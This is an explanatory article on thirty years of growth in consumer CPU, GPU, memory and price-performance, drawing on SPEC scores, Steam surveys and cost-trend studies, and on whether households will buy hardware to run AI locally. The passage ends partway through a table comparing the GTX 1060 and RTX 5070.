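# Thirty years of growth in consumer computing power, and whether people will buy and use hardware for running AI

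## What is consumer computing power, and what is the argument about it?

Consumer computing power is the speed and memory of the desktop and laptop computers, graphics cards, game consoles and phones that people buy for themselves, at prices a household might pay. The term excludes servers and data-centre chips. Since the early 1990s, the processors in home computers have become more than a hundred times faster, and their graphics performance and memory capacity have grown by far larger factors. Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) today type into a phone or laptop, but the AI itself runs on a company's servers. A good home machine can now run some AI models by itself, so it is an open question whether households will own the hardware for AI or keep renting it.

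### Processors and memory

The CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. It carries out the instructions for tasks as different as opening a file and laying out a web page. A modern CPU has several processors, called cores, on one chip. Its clock speed is the number of cycles each core completes per second, and one gigahertz is a billion cycles per second.

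The GPU (graphics processing unit) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw graphics for games. A screen has millions of dots, and the colour of each can usually be worked out without waiting for the others, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. People also use GPUs for AI and cryptocurrency mining, because the calculations inside an AI model and the guesses that miners make for money can be split up in much the same way.

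Memory holds programs and data while a processor works on them. Its capacity, measured in gigabytes, is how much it can hold, and its bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it. A graphics card usually has its own memory, with much higher bandwidth than the computer's main memory. An AI model that does not fit in memory runs very slowly or not at all. Even when a model fits, memory bandwidth often limits its speed.

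### Peak speed and real speed

The usual measure of arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a million teraflops. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so FLOP/s figures are comparable only if they refer to the same number format.

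Manufacturers normally quote a peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every cycle. Some tasks come close to this peak, but many others fall short because the units have to wait for data. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) jokingly calls the peak rate "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing", which slightly exaggerates the problem.

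Suppose a graphics card with a peak of 100 teraflops and a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second runs an AI model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), each stored in two bytes. To write each word or piece of a word, the card must read all 16 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 16 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in all, which takes 0.16 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99% of the time, and doubling their number would barely make the model faster.

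*MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), a mathematical model of AI hardware, gives the same result for a real example, an 8-billion-parameter language model on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre chip. Ten per cent more memory bandwidth cuts the time to produce each piece of text by 8.8%, but ten per cent more peak FLOP/s does not reduce it. FLOP/s matters more when the language model reads a long question before answering, because it can process all the words together and keep the arithmetic units busy. So one stage of a program may depend on FLOP/s and the next on bandwidth.

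The gap between GPUs' computing speed and their memory bandwidth has been widening. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) compared NVIDIA's GPUs of 2012 and 2022 and found that peak speed on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Their subject is data-centre hardware, but a home buyer who compares graphics cards by teraflops alone can also overlook memory bandwidth.

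A benchmark avoids some of this by timing real work. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit organisation that has set such tests since 1988. It defines a computer benchmark as a known set of operations by which performance can be measured: a fixed workload, and a number at the end, such as the seconds the machine took. The CPU suite that SPEC (2026) released in May has 52 tests drawn from 38 applications, among them a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a model of the sun's magnetic field. (AI researchers also use the word "benchmark" for the exams they set to AI models, which measure something else entirely.)

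Benchmarks also have weaknesses. Manufacturers often tune their machines for the tests, as the National Research Council pointed out, and a score helps a buyer only if the tests resemble the buyer's own work. Silber-Chaussumier, who chairs the committee behind SPEC's 2026 CPU suite, writes in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* that machines from different makers excel at different tasks. SPEC's previous CPU suite dates from 2017, and older ones go back to the 1980s, so a thirty-year comparison has to combine scores from different tests.

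### Price-performance and doubling time

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation where a source says so. If a $500 graphics card runs at 10 teraflops and a later $1,000 card runs at 40, speed has quadrupled but price-performance has only doubled. The National Research Council gives a reason to care about each measure. Higher speed makes some computations worth doing, since a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes 24 hours to compute. Better price-performance lets people afford computing for more uses, such as spreadsheets, which would not have justified buying a million-dollar mainframe.

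Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. The formula is

growth = 2^(years / doubling time)

The best-known example is the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at about 50 and expected it to keep doubling every year. Ten years at that rate gives 2^10, or 1,024-fold, growth, which turns 50 components into about 51,000. Moore's forecast for 1975 was 65,000. Doubling every two years would give only 2^5, or 32-fold, growth over the same decade, so a modest error in the doubling time leads to a very large error in total growth over thirty years.

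### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, was writing about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes more of the chips faulty. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, and that number was doubling every year. Moore later lengthened the interval to two years. In its present form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its work, doubles about every two years. The number of transistors alone is not enough to work out how fast a chip will run.

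The link to speed came from a second regularity. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains the reasoning. The power a transistor uses is roughly its capacitance (the charge it must shift at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage times the number of times it switches each second. If its dimensions and voltage are cut to 70%, its capacitance falls to 70% and the square of the voltage to 49%, and the lower capacitance lets it switch about 1.43 times as often. The transistor then uses about half the power and takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit in the same space, each about 43% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat.

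This is Dennard scaling, and for decades it made Moore's law look like a law about speed. It stopped because engineers had trouble lowering the voltage below about one volt, and because the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Shape of Code dates the halt to 2007, when CPU clock speeds stopped rising. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2009) puts the end of rapid growth in single-processor speed at 2004. Transistors kept shrinking afterward, though more slowly since about 2014. Moore's law held for years after Dennard scaling ended, so the two are separate claims.

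Chip makers used the extra transistors to add more cores instead of making each core faster. A program gains from more cores only if programmers can divide its work among them, which is hard for much everyday software but works well for graphics and AI. This is one reason the CPUs and GPUs in home computers have sped up by different amounts.

### The argument, in four claims

People who expect AI to move into the home often reason from this history. The reasoning contains four separate claims:

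1. Machines keep getting more capable for the money.
2. People keep buying the more capable machines.
3. The extra capacity gets used.
4. So households will come to own hardware that runs strong AI.

Nathan Myhrvold, then head of Microsoft's Advanced Technology Group, put forward the first three in an interview with Brand (1995), in *The Physicist*. He observed that each time computers became more powerful, old customers upgraded and programmers used the new capability as fast as chip makers could supply it. Microsoft Word, for example, had grown from 27,000 lines of code to about 2 million. He said that people who thought users already had enough power had been "dead wrong" every time. He also expected another millionfold gain in twenty years, or a doubling every year, but home processors improved far more slowly than that.

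Other writers extend the argument to AI. Ahn (2026), in *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC*, compares today's AI with the age of the mainframe, when users sat at terminals and a large central computer did all the computing. Ahn expects the AI that people rely on daily to move to personal devices, as computing did, but expects companies to keep training the most advanced models centrally. Together, the four claims go further than either Myhrvold or Ahn does, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

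Comparing benchmark scores with inflation-adjusted prices can show whether machines get more capable for the money. A long upward trend can include bad years. Ma and Patterson note that memory prices surged in 2026 because of unexpected demand, but they expect the long decline in the cost of ordinary memory to resume.

Evidence on whether people keep buying comes from sales figures, how long owners keep their machines and which models they choose. A purchase doesn't necessarily show that the buyer wanted more power, because shops don't stock the processors of 1995 and anyone who replaces a broken laptop gets a more capable one. Stronger evidence would be people replacing machines that still work, or paying extra for the faster model. Even then, their motive may not be a wish for more power. Memex's *As Moore’s Law runs out of steam, it’ll be back to the future* summarises a 1997 lecture by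 Myhrvold, whose third "law of software" is that people buy new hardware because the software requires it. Demand may also have limits. TechSpot, in a history of the home PC since 1993, judges the modern CPU too powerful for most of what people do with it.

"Used" can mean two things in this argument. One is that software absorbed the gains, which it plainly did. Larus found that the processor and memory Microsoft recommended for Windows grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. In the program that sends pages to a printer, for example, the image of a single page grew from 1 megabyte in Windows 95 to 96 megabytes in 2008, because printers had gained finer resolution and full colour. But Larus offered this account as a set of hypotheses, since nobody had systematically measured where the gains went. The other meaning is utilisation, the share of a computer's capacity in use over a period. This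 may be very low, because a computer might need its full speed for two seconds to open a document and then wait while its owner reads. Only measurements of running machines can show whether it is. Volunteer computing, in which people lend spare capacity to research projects, and cryptocurrency mining show what owners did when offered a use for idle capacity.

The claim about AI needs the most evidence, starting with what home machines can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that one top gaming card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the lag may be longer in real use. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions and found that they could handle 88.7% of them if each question went to the small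 model best suited to it. The best single model handled 71.4%. The questions were one-off exchanges, which are much easier than the long tasks that people now give AI agents.

Whether such results are good enough depends on what "strong" means. If it means equal to the best AI that anyone can rent, home hardware has to meet a standard that keeps rising. Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue for a lower standard, and the history of computing supports them. Personal computers took over work from mainframes without having to outperform them, once they could meet users' needs on the power available to a small machine.

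Even if a consumer machine can run useful AI, people may not buy it for that purpose. Judging whether they will requires evidence about what people buy and about the price of the alternative, which is to use AI running in data centres. Cheaper computing does not necessarily favour owning the hardware, because data centres also benefit from better chips and can share each one among many customers, while a household's chip would sit idle for most of the day. Moore allowed for both outcomes in 1965, when he predicted that integrated circuits would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer".

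## How much faster have home computers become in thirty years?

The parts of a home computer have improved at such different rates that no single figure describes them all. Since 1996, main memory has grown about a thousandfold, and CPUs have become more than a hundred times faster. Graphics chips had no speed worth quoting in FLOP/s in 1996 and now reach tens of teraflops. CPUs have the longest performance record because SPEC has tested them throughout the period.

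### Thirty-three years of SPEC scores

In Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (March 2026), Derek Jones joined the results from five generations of SPEC's integer tests into one series. These tests are programs, such as compilers and file compressors, that mostly handle whole numbers, text and logic. They resemble everyday software more than SPEC's floating-point tests, which are largely scientific simulations.

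SPEC replaces the tests every few years, and the same computer then gets a different score, sometimes very different. Jones therefore looked for computers with scores on both the old and the new version, and used them to fit a formula that converts one score into the other. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) gives the formula for the step from the 2006 tests to the 2017 tests, based on 780 systems:

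2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

A computer that scored 40 on the older tests should score about 4.8 on the newer ones, and a computer that scored 80 should score about 9.2. With all the results on one scale, Jones fitted a growth rate to the lifetime of each version:

| Period | Annual growth | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 26.2% | 2.0-fold |
| 1995–2000 | 25.9% | 3.2-fold |
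| 2000–2007 | 14.2% | 2.5-fold |
| 2007–2017 | 13.9% | 3.7-fold |
| 2017–2025 | 10.5% | 2.2-fold |

The first two rows multiply to 6.4, and multiplying that by 2.5, 3.7 and 2.2 gives a total speedup of about 130 times. Jones describes it as "over 100 times". Speed doubles every three years at 26% annual growth and every seven years at 10.5%. If the pace of the 1990s had lasted until 2025, CPUs would have become about 2,000 times faster.

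### How far to trust the series

SPEC allows people to join old and new scores but calls such comparisons "inherently approximate" (SPEC, 2023). The conversion ratio depends on which computers are used to link the two tests, and older programs exercise different parts of a machine. In *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) checked how well two such conversions predict computers' actual scores on the newer tests. The conversions explained between 70% and 89% of the variation in those scores. A series from 1992 to 2025 needs four such conversions, and if each were 10% off in the same direction, the 130-fold gain could be 90-fold or 190-fold.

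The estimated gain depends much more on the choice of results than on the conversion. In the trend Wang and colleagues fitted, scores doubled ten times between April 1996 and October 2020, a gain of about 1,000-fold. Jones's rates give only about 30-fold for the same years. Part of the gap comes from automatic parallelisation, in which the compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) splits a test across several cores. A test of how fast one program runs then becomes a test of the whole chip. Wang and colleagues found that results with this option scored about nine times higher than results without it, though the computers that used it were also newer. One test in the 2006 suite, libquantum, sped up so much with this option that it distorted the overall score, and SPEC dropped it from the next version.

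Manufacturers have found other ways to raise their scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 results from the 2017 suite because Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one test.

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) used 5,052 results for 715 CPU models and tried to remove the effect of automatic parallelisation by discarding the six tests that seemed to benefit most from it. A line drawn by eye through the mainstream desktop brands rises 28-fold from 1996 to 2004 and 4.6-fold over the next eight years, for a total of 129-fold by early 2012. At Jones's rates, the same increase takes from 1992 to 2025.

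Jones's series probably understates the gain for a good desktop. In 2025 Jones counted 9,161 results from the 2017 tests, and fewer than 100 came from consumer families such as Intel's Core and AMD's Ryzen. Nearly all the rest came from server chips, which tend to have many cores at modest clock speeds. Clock speeds also suggest that the series is too low. Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 MHz in 1993, and a good desktop chip now reaches 5.5 GHz, about 90 times as much. If the total gain were only 130-fold, thirty years of better design would have added very little beyond clock speed, yet mainstream chips nearly quadrupled their scores between 2004 and 2011 without any rise in clock speed. Extending the 2012 estimate at Jones's later rates gives a gain of roughly 500-fold since 1996, so "over 100 times" is best read as a minimum.

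The years since 2006 are easier to check because SPEC's 2017 suite scores every machine against a server chip from 2006, so no scores need converting. Chips and Cheese (2024) found that current consumer cores are more than ten times faster than that chip. Jones's rates give about an eightfold increase over the same period, which is reasonably close.

Textbooks often quote a higher figure for the early years. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, puts growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22% after that. One reason is that the usual textbook curve, as Hennessy (2020) labels it, plots the highest score in each year, so it follows the best machine rather than the average one. That can't fully explain the higher figure, because the line through mainstream chips in *A Look Back* also works out at 52% a year from 1996 to 2004. The sources disagree about how fast performance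 grew in the 1990s, but they all agree that growth has slowed since.

Extending the series past 2025 will be harder because SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores into scores on its 2026 suite. SPEC also raised the suite's memory use from 16 to 64 gigabytes, which is more than most home computers have. The new suite doesn't seem to change the established ranking of chips, at least among the desktop chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA that ServeTheHome tested.

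### Why CPUs slowed down

Dennard scaling needed voltage to fall to 70% with each new generation of chips, but González found that the minimum supply voltage fell by only about 15% per generation, to 85%. If capacitance and switching speed still change as Dennard described, the power a transistor uses falls to

0.7 × 0.85² × 1.43 = 0.72

of what it was. But the transistor takes up only 49% of its old area. The same patch of silicon therefore gives off 47% more heat, and after three generations more than three times as much.

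From 1993 to early 2004, the clock speed of Intel's desktop chips rose 53-fold, from 60 to 3,200 MHz. Growth then slowed because home computers could not shed the heat that much faster chips would have produced. *A History of Computer Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) shows chip power rising exponentially for years, then levelling off along with clock speed. Intel's Core i9-14900K, a top desktop chip of 2023, can reach 6,000 MHz, less than double the speed of nearly twenty years earlier. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (jia.je, 2026) found that only one core of the chip tested could hold that speed reliably.

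Designers turned to getting more work out of each cycle. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3,200 MHz and scored 8.1 on the adjusted scale in *A Look Back*. A budget Pentium from June 2011 ran at 2,900 MHz and scored 31.7. Newer cores can work on several instructions at once, and they predict which way a program will branch so they can start on the next instructions early. These gains are hard to sustain because a step in a program often depends on the result of the one before it, and a core has to throw away work when it predicts the wrong branch.

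Larger caches also helped. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. Without it, a core would spend much of its time waiting for main memory. The 1993 Pentium had 16 kilobytes of cache, while the Core i9-13900K, according to TechSpot, has 36 megabytes that all its cores share, plus smaller caches for the individual cores. Jones suspects that bigger caches account for most of the recent gains.

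Jones also compared how clock speed and memory bandwidth affected scores in the 2017 tests. The fastest clock in the sample was 2.8 times as fast as the slowest, a difference that changed the score by about 22%. Memory bandwidth varied by about the same factor and changed the score twofold. However, newer chips usually come with newer memory, so some of the effect that Jones attributes to bandwidth may come from other improvements in the chips.

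From the mid-2000s, computers gained more cores rather than higher clock speeds. The computers in Wang and colleagues' data had one core on average in the 1995 tests and 16.5 in the 2017 tests, while average clock speed barely changed after the 2006 tests. Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide among them. If they can divide 80% of a program's work among eight cores and the other 20% has to run on one, the program takes 0.2 + 0.8/8, or 0.3, of its original time. It then runs about 3.3 times as fast, and no number of cores could make it more than five times as fast. According to ServeTheHome, there was no comparably large change in CPU design between 2017 and 2026.

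Chip makers also added circuits that do only one job, such as decoding video, encrypting data or doing the arithmetic in AI models. A video decoder uses far less power than general-purpose cores to play the same film, which is one reason a thin laptop can play films for hours. SPEC's CPU tests measure the general-purpose cores, so their results don't include these gains.

The timing of the slowdown is less clear than this account suggests. In Jones's series, growth falls sharply with the 2000 tests and hardly changes in 2007, when Jones says Dennard scaling ended. The National Research Council dates the slowdown to about 2004, so Jones's 14.2% for 2000 to 2007 may average fast years with slow ones. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with no break, in which the doubling that ended in late 1999 took 17 months and the doubling that ended in late 2020 took 66.

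### Why instruction counts show larger gains

TechSpot's figures, which count instructions per second, show a much larger gain of about 3,000 to 8,000 times. The 1993 Pentium carried out more than 100 million instructions a second, and a modern CPU in a similar test carries out 300 to 800 billion. (The article gives the modern figure as 300,000 to 800,000, but its comparison makes sense only if that means millions.)

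The instruction count adds up the work of every core. An eight-core chip at 5.5 GHz has about 90 times the Pentium's clock speed and eight times as many cores. Together these give a more than 700-fold increase, before counting any extra instructions per cycle. Tests of this kind also tend to repeat a short loop that fits in the cache, so the cores rarely wait for memory. Most everyday programs wait for memory more often, and many of them keep only one or two cores busy. TechSpot argues that real gains are higher than the instruction count suggests because memory has improved so much, but the SPEC results suggest they are lower.

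### Graphics, memory and storage

The table below describes an ordinary well-equipped home desktop at four dates. Speeds and bandwidths are based on the manufacturers' specifications for the parts named. The memory and storage sizes were common at each date.

| Part | About 1996 | About 2006 | About 2016 | About 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Intel Pentium, 166 MHz, 1 core | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300, 1.87 GHz, 2 cores | Intel Core i5-6500, up to 3.6 GHz, 4 cores | AMD Ryzen 7 9700X, up to 5.5 GHz, 8 cores |
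| Main memory | 16 MB | 1 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Main memory bandwidth | 0.27 GB/s | 8.5 GB/s | 34 GB/s | 90 GB/s |
| Graphics chip | S3 ViRGE | NVIDIA GeForce 8600 GT | NVIDIA GTX 1060 | NVIDIA RTX 5070 |
| Peak GPU speed (32-bit numbers) | none to quote | 0.08 teraflops | 4.4 teraflops | 31 teraflops |
| Graphics memory | 2 MB | 256 MB | 6 GB | 12 GB |
| Graphics memory bandwidth | under 1 GB/s | 22 GB/s | 192 GB/s | 672 GB/s |
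| Storage | 1.6 GB hard disk | 250 GB hard disk | 1 TB hard disk | 1 TB solid-state drive |

A GPU's peak speed is the number of its arithmetic units times its clock speed times two, since each unit can do a multiplication and an addition in one cycle. The RTX 5070 has 6,144 units at 2.51 GHz, which gives 30.8 teraflops. The GeForce 8600 GT, released in spring 2007, is a better starting point than the 1996 chip because it belongs to NVIDIA's first generation of GPUs with general arithmetic units. The 1996 chip could fill in the pixels of a simple 3D picture, but the CPU had to work out where the shapes went.

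From that card to the RTX 5070, peak speed rose about 400-fold, graphics memory 48-fold and memory bandwidth 30-fold. Home graphics cards therefore show the same imbalance as the data-centre chips that Ma and Patterson compared. GPU speed also kept growing faster than CPU speed in the last decade. Peak GPU speed in the table rises sevenfold after 2016, whereas CPU speed would rise about 2.7-fold in ten years at Jones's latest rate. Part of the GPU gain reflects a higher price, since the RTX 5070 cost about twice as much at launch as the GTX 1060.

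Growth in main memory has slowed the most. Memory grew 64-fold in the table's first decade, eightfold in the second and only twofold in the third. Storage capacity appears to have stopped growing after 2016, but a cheap solid-state drive can read about 5,000 megabytes a second, compared with about 150 for the hard disk. Many people would notice that change more than any improvement in the CPU, because it shortens the wait when a computer starts or opens a large program.

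### The best machine on sale and the typical machine in use

Most people own a computer slower than the best one on sale. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top card of the RTX 5070's generation, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a peak of about 105 teraflops, more than three times the 5070's. Figures for such cards show what a household could buy, but the best regular evidence of what people own comes from Valve's monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, its game store. Valve (2010) called the results "a useful cross-section" of its community's equipment. The survey covers only PC gamers who agree to take part, and their computers are probably more powerful than the average family laptop.

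In November 2026 the RTX 5070 was the most common graphics card in the survey, with 3.68% of systems (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026). Its share had fallen from 3.78% a month earlier, when it tied with the five-year-old RTX 3060 (Schroth, *November Steam Survey*, 2026), and it took the lead only because the older card's share fell further. HardverFokusz.hu nevertheless takes the lead as a sign that gamers are moving to the new generation.

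Since even the leading card is in fewer than one system in 25, the spread of memory sizes and core counts gives a better idea of the typical machine:

| Most common in Steam's survey | 2012 | September 2017 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | 1 GB (38%) | 2 GB | 8 GB (35%) |
| CPU cores | 2 (51%) | – | 8 (29%) |
| Main memory | – | – | 16 GB (41%) |

The 2012 figures come from Martin's *Steam post 2012 hardware and software survey results*, and the 2017 figure from GameSpot's *Steam Hardware Survey Breakdown And Analysis (September 2017)* (2017). The most common amount of graphics memory grew eightfold in fourteen years, doubling about every five years. The most common card can have more memory than the typical machine. In 2017 it was the GTX 1060, with 3 or 6 gigabytes, when the most common amount of graphics memory was 2 gigabytes. In 2026 it is a 12-gigabyte card, and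 the most common amount is 8. The last two columns of the table of home desktops therefore describe a better computer than many gamers own. Only 2.3% of systems in November 2026 had a card with 24 gigabytes.

The survey is unreliable over short periods. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* reports a fall of more than 5% in the share of systems with 32 gigabytes of main memory in the October 2026 survey. Few owners can have removed memory, so the change was more likely in who answered. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* gives the share of systems with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory as 8.1% in November 2025. That share was 25.9% in July 2026 and 17.1% in November. HotHardware suspected that the July figure included many machines without a separate graphics card, whose graphics chips share the main memory,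 and others where Steam had mistaken main memory for graphics memory. The share with 8 gigabytes was steadier, at 33.4% in November 2025 and 35.0% a year later, so the most common amount of graphics memory did not grow in that year.

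## How much more computing does the same money buy?

The RTX 5070 has seven times the GTX 1060's peak speed, but it also costs more, so it gives a buyer only three or four times the peak speed per dollar. In the 1990s, speed per dollar doubled about every year. For graphics cards, it has doubled roughly every three to four years since the early 2010s, and memory per dollar has improved even more slowly.

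Researchers have published doubling times from under one year to more than ten. They disagree mostly because they measured different years, chips and kinds of arithmetic. They also report growth in different units. A tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, so growing tenfold every ten years is the same as doubling about every three.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that the cost of a teraflop on data-centre GPUs falls 30% a year, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reports that GPU performance per dollar rises about 30% a year. The first rate is faster. If a teraflop costs 30% less, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much computing. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, compared with 2.6 years for a 30% rise.

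### From adding machines to the PC

The longest series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the PCs of 2006. Nordhaus measured speed as the number of times a second a machine can complete a standard set of calculations, using simple addition for the oldest devices and benchmarks such as SPEC's for the newest. To get the hourly cost of owning a machine, he charged 10% of its price each year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread that over 2,000 hours of use a year, added running costs and corrected for inflation. By this method, a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour before electricity.

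The cost of a calculation fell at a logarithmic rate of 74.3% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 60.8% a year from 1995 to 2006. A logarithmic rate compounds continuously, so at 60.8% a dollar buys e^0.608, or 1.84, times as much computing as it did a year earlier. The computing a dollar buys doubled every 0.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second.

Nordhaus also joined up scores from WorldBench, a set of PC tests published by the magazine *PC World*, which provide a narrower but more useful check for home computers. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 68% a year from 1992 to 2002, doubling every 1.3 years. In Jones's SPEC series, speed grew only 26% a year in the 1990s. For both figures to be right, PC prices would have had to fall by a quarter every year, taking a $2,500 computer down to $140 in ten years. Prices didn't fall nearly that much, which is another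 reason to treat Jones's series as a minimum.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found slower growth over a longer period in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They used John McCallum's collection of computer prices and speeds going back to the 1940s, with prices in 2007 dollars. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that researches how fast AI may develop, summarises the results. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling every 1.7 years. FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, doubling every 2.3 years. The FLOP/s figures come from LINPACK, a program that solves large sets of equations, which is more demanding than running simple instructions.

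Their average includes slow growth in the 1970s and 1980s. In the last years of the series, instructions per dollar doubled about every 1.1 years, which matches Nordhaus's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nordhaus also took much of the modern performance data from McCallum.

### Graphics cards since 2006

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the pace of the 1990s had not lasted. It divided peak 32-bit speed by launch price for the hardware with the lowest price per FLOP/s, which by then meant GPUs. Over the previous eight to ten years, the most speed a dollar could buy had grown at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with tenfold about every 4 years over the quarter-century before that. The doubling time had therefore risen from 1.2 years to between 3.0 and 4.8 years.

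A second test used scores from PassMark, a benchmark that people run on their own machines. It used prices at the time rather than launch prices, so an old card sold cheaply could count as good value. This test gave 3.7 years. Grace (2017), writing about the project, called the data "a real mess" and warned that errors could hide a threefold gain.

Epoch AI had much more data, covering 470 GPUs that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For "top" GPUs, meaning those with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). AI Impacts also tracked the best value on sale, so its range of 3.0 to 4.8 years is best compared with the 2.95-year figure, which falls just below it. Epoch AI doesn't describe any correction for inflation. Correcting for 2% annual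 inflation would shorten the 2.46-year doubling time to about 2.3 years.

Much of the remaining gap is a matter of dates. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, put the same GPU data into 2021 dollars and allowed the trend to bend in 2015. The doubling time was 2.1 years before the bend and 3.7 after it. (They print the later rate as about 8% a year, but it is a base-10 logarithm and means 21% more speed per dollar each year.)

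Growth in performance per dollar slowed far more for CPUs. Measured by how quickly a chip finishes one integer task, performance per dollar doubled every 2.7 years from 2000 to 2005, every 4.8 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 12.5 years after that. The last figure is so uncertain that there may have been no gain at all after 2015. Measured by throughput, which increases with extra cores, performance per dollar still doubled every 5.9 years over that period.

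| Estimate | What a dollar bought | Years | Prices | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard calculations, all computers | 1985–1995 | 2006 dollars, with running costs | 0.9 |
| Nordhaus | Same | 1995–2006 | Same | 1.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions per second | 1940s–2000s | 2007 dollars | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s on LINPACK | 1940s–2000s | 2007 dollars | 2.3 |
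| AI Impacts | Peak FLOP/s, best-value GPUs | About 2007–2017 | Launch prices | 3.0–4.8 |
| Epoch AI | Peak FLOP/s, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | No adjustment stated | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | Peak FLOP/s, best-value GPUs | 2006–2021 | No adjustment stated | 3.0 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Peak FLOP/s, all GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2021 dollars | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Same | 2015–2022 | 2021 dollars | 3.7 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPU speed on one integer task | 2015–2022 | 2021 dollars | 12.5 |

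A trend drawn between two cards can look much faster than any of the recent GPU figures if the first card was expensive for its performance. A chart by Ponce runs from NVIDIA's GTX 280 of 2008, at about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per 2024 dollar, to AMD's RX 7900 XTX of 2022, at over 50 billion. A hundredfold gain in fourteen and a half years is a doubling every 2.2 years. But the GTX 280 was an expensive flagship. AMD's Radeon HD 4850, released the same month for $199, had a peak of 1 teraflop, which is about seven times as much computing power per dollar. Measured from that card to the RX 7900 XTX, the doubling time is nearly four years.

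None of the GPU figures in the table account for electricity or better software. The same two caveats apply to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar series in 2024 dollars. Software matters a great deal for AI services, where *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year.

### Two cards, five answers

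The GTX 1060 led Steam's survey in 2017 and the RTX 5070 leads it now, so comparing them is a fair way to show what ordinary buyers gained. The 6-gigabyte GTX 1060 launched in July 2016 at $250, which TechSpot puts at $320 in 2024 dollars, or about $330 in March 2025 dollars. The RTX 5070 launched that month at $549, 1.66 times as much. Dividing each gain in the specifications by 1.66 therefore gives the gain per inflation-adjusted dollar.

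| Measure | GTX 1060 | RTX 5070 | Gain | Gain per 2025 dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6 GB | 12 GB | 2.0× | 1.2× | 32 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 192 GB/s | 672 GB/s | 3.5× | 2.1× | 8 years |
| Peak 32-bit speed | 4.4 teraflops | 30.8 teraflops | 7.0× | 4.2× | 4.2 years |
| Peak operations × bits per number | 140 trillion | 1,976 trillion | 14× | 8.5× | 2.8 years |
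| Headline operations per second | 4.4 trillion (32-bit) | 988 trillion (4-bit) | 225× | 135× | 1.2 years |

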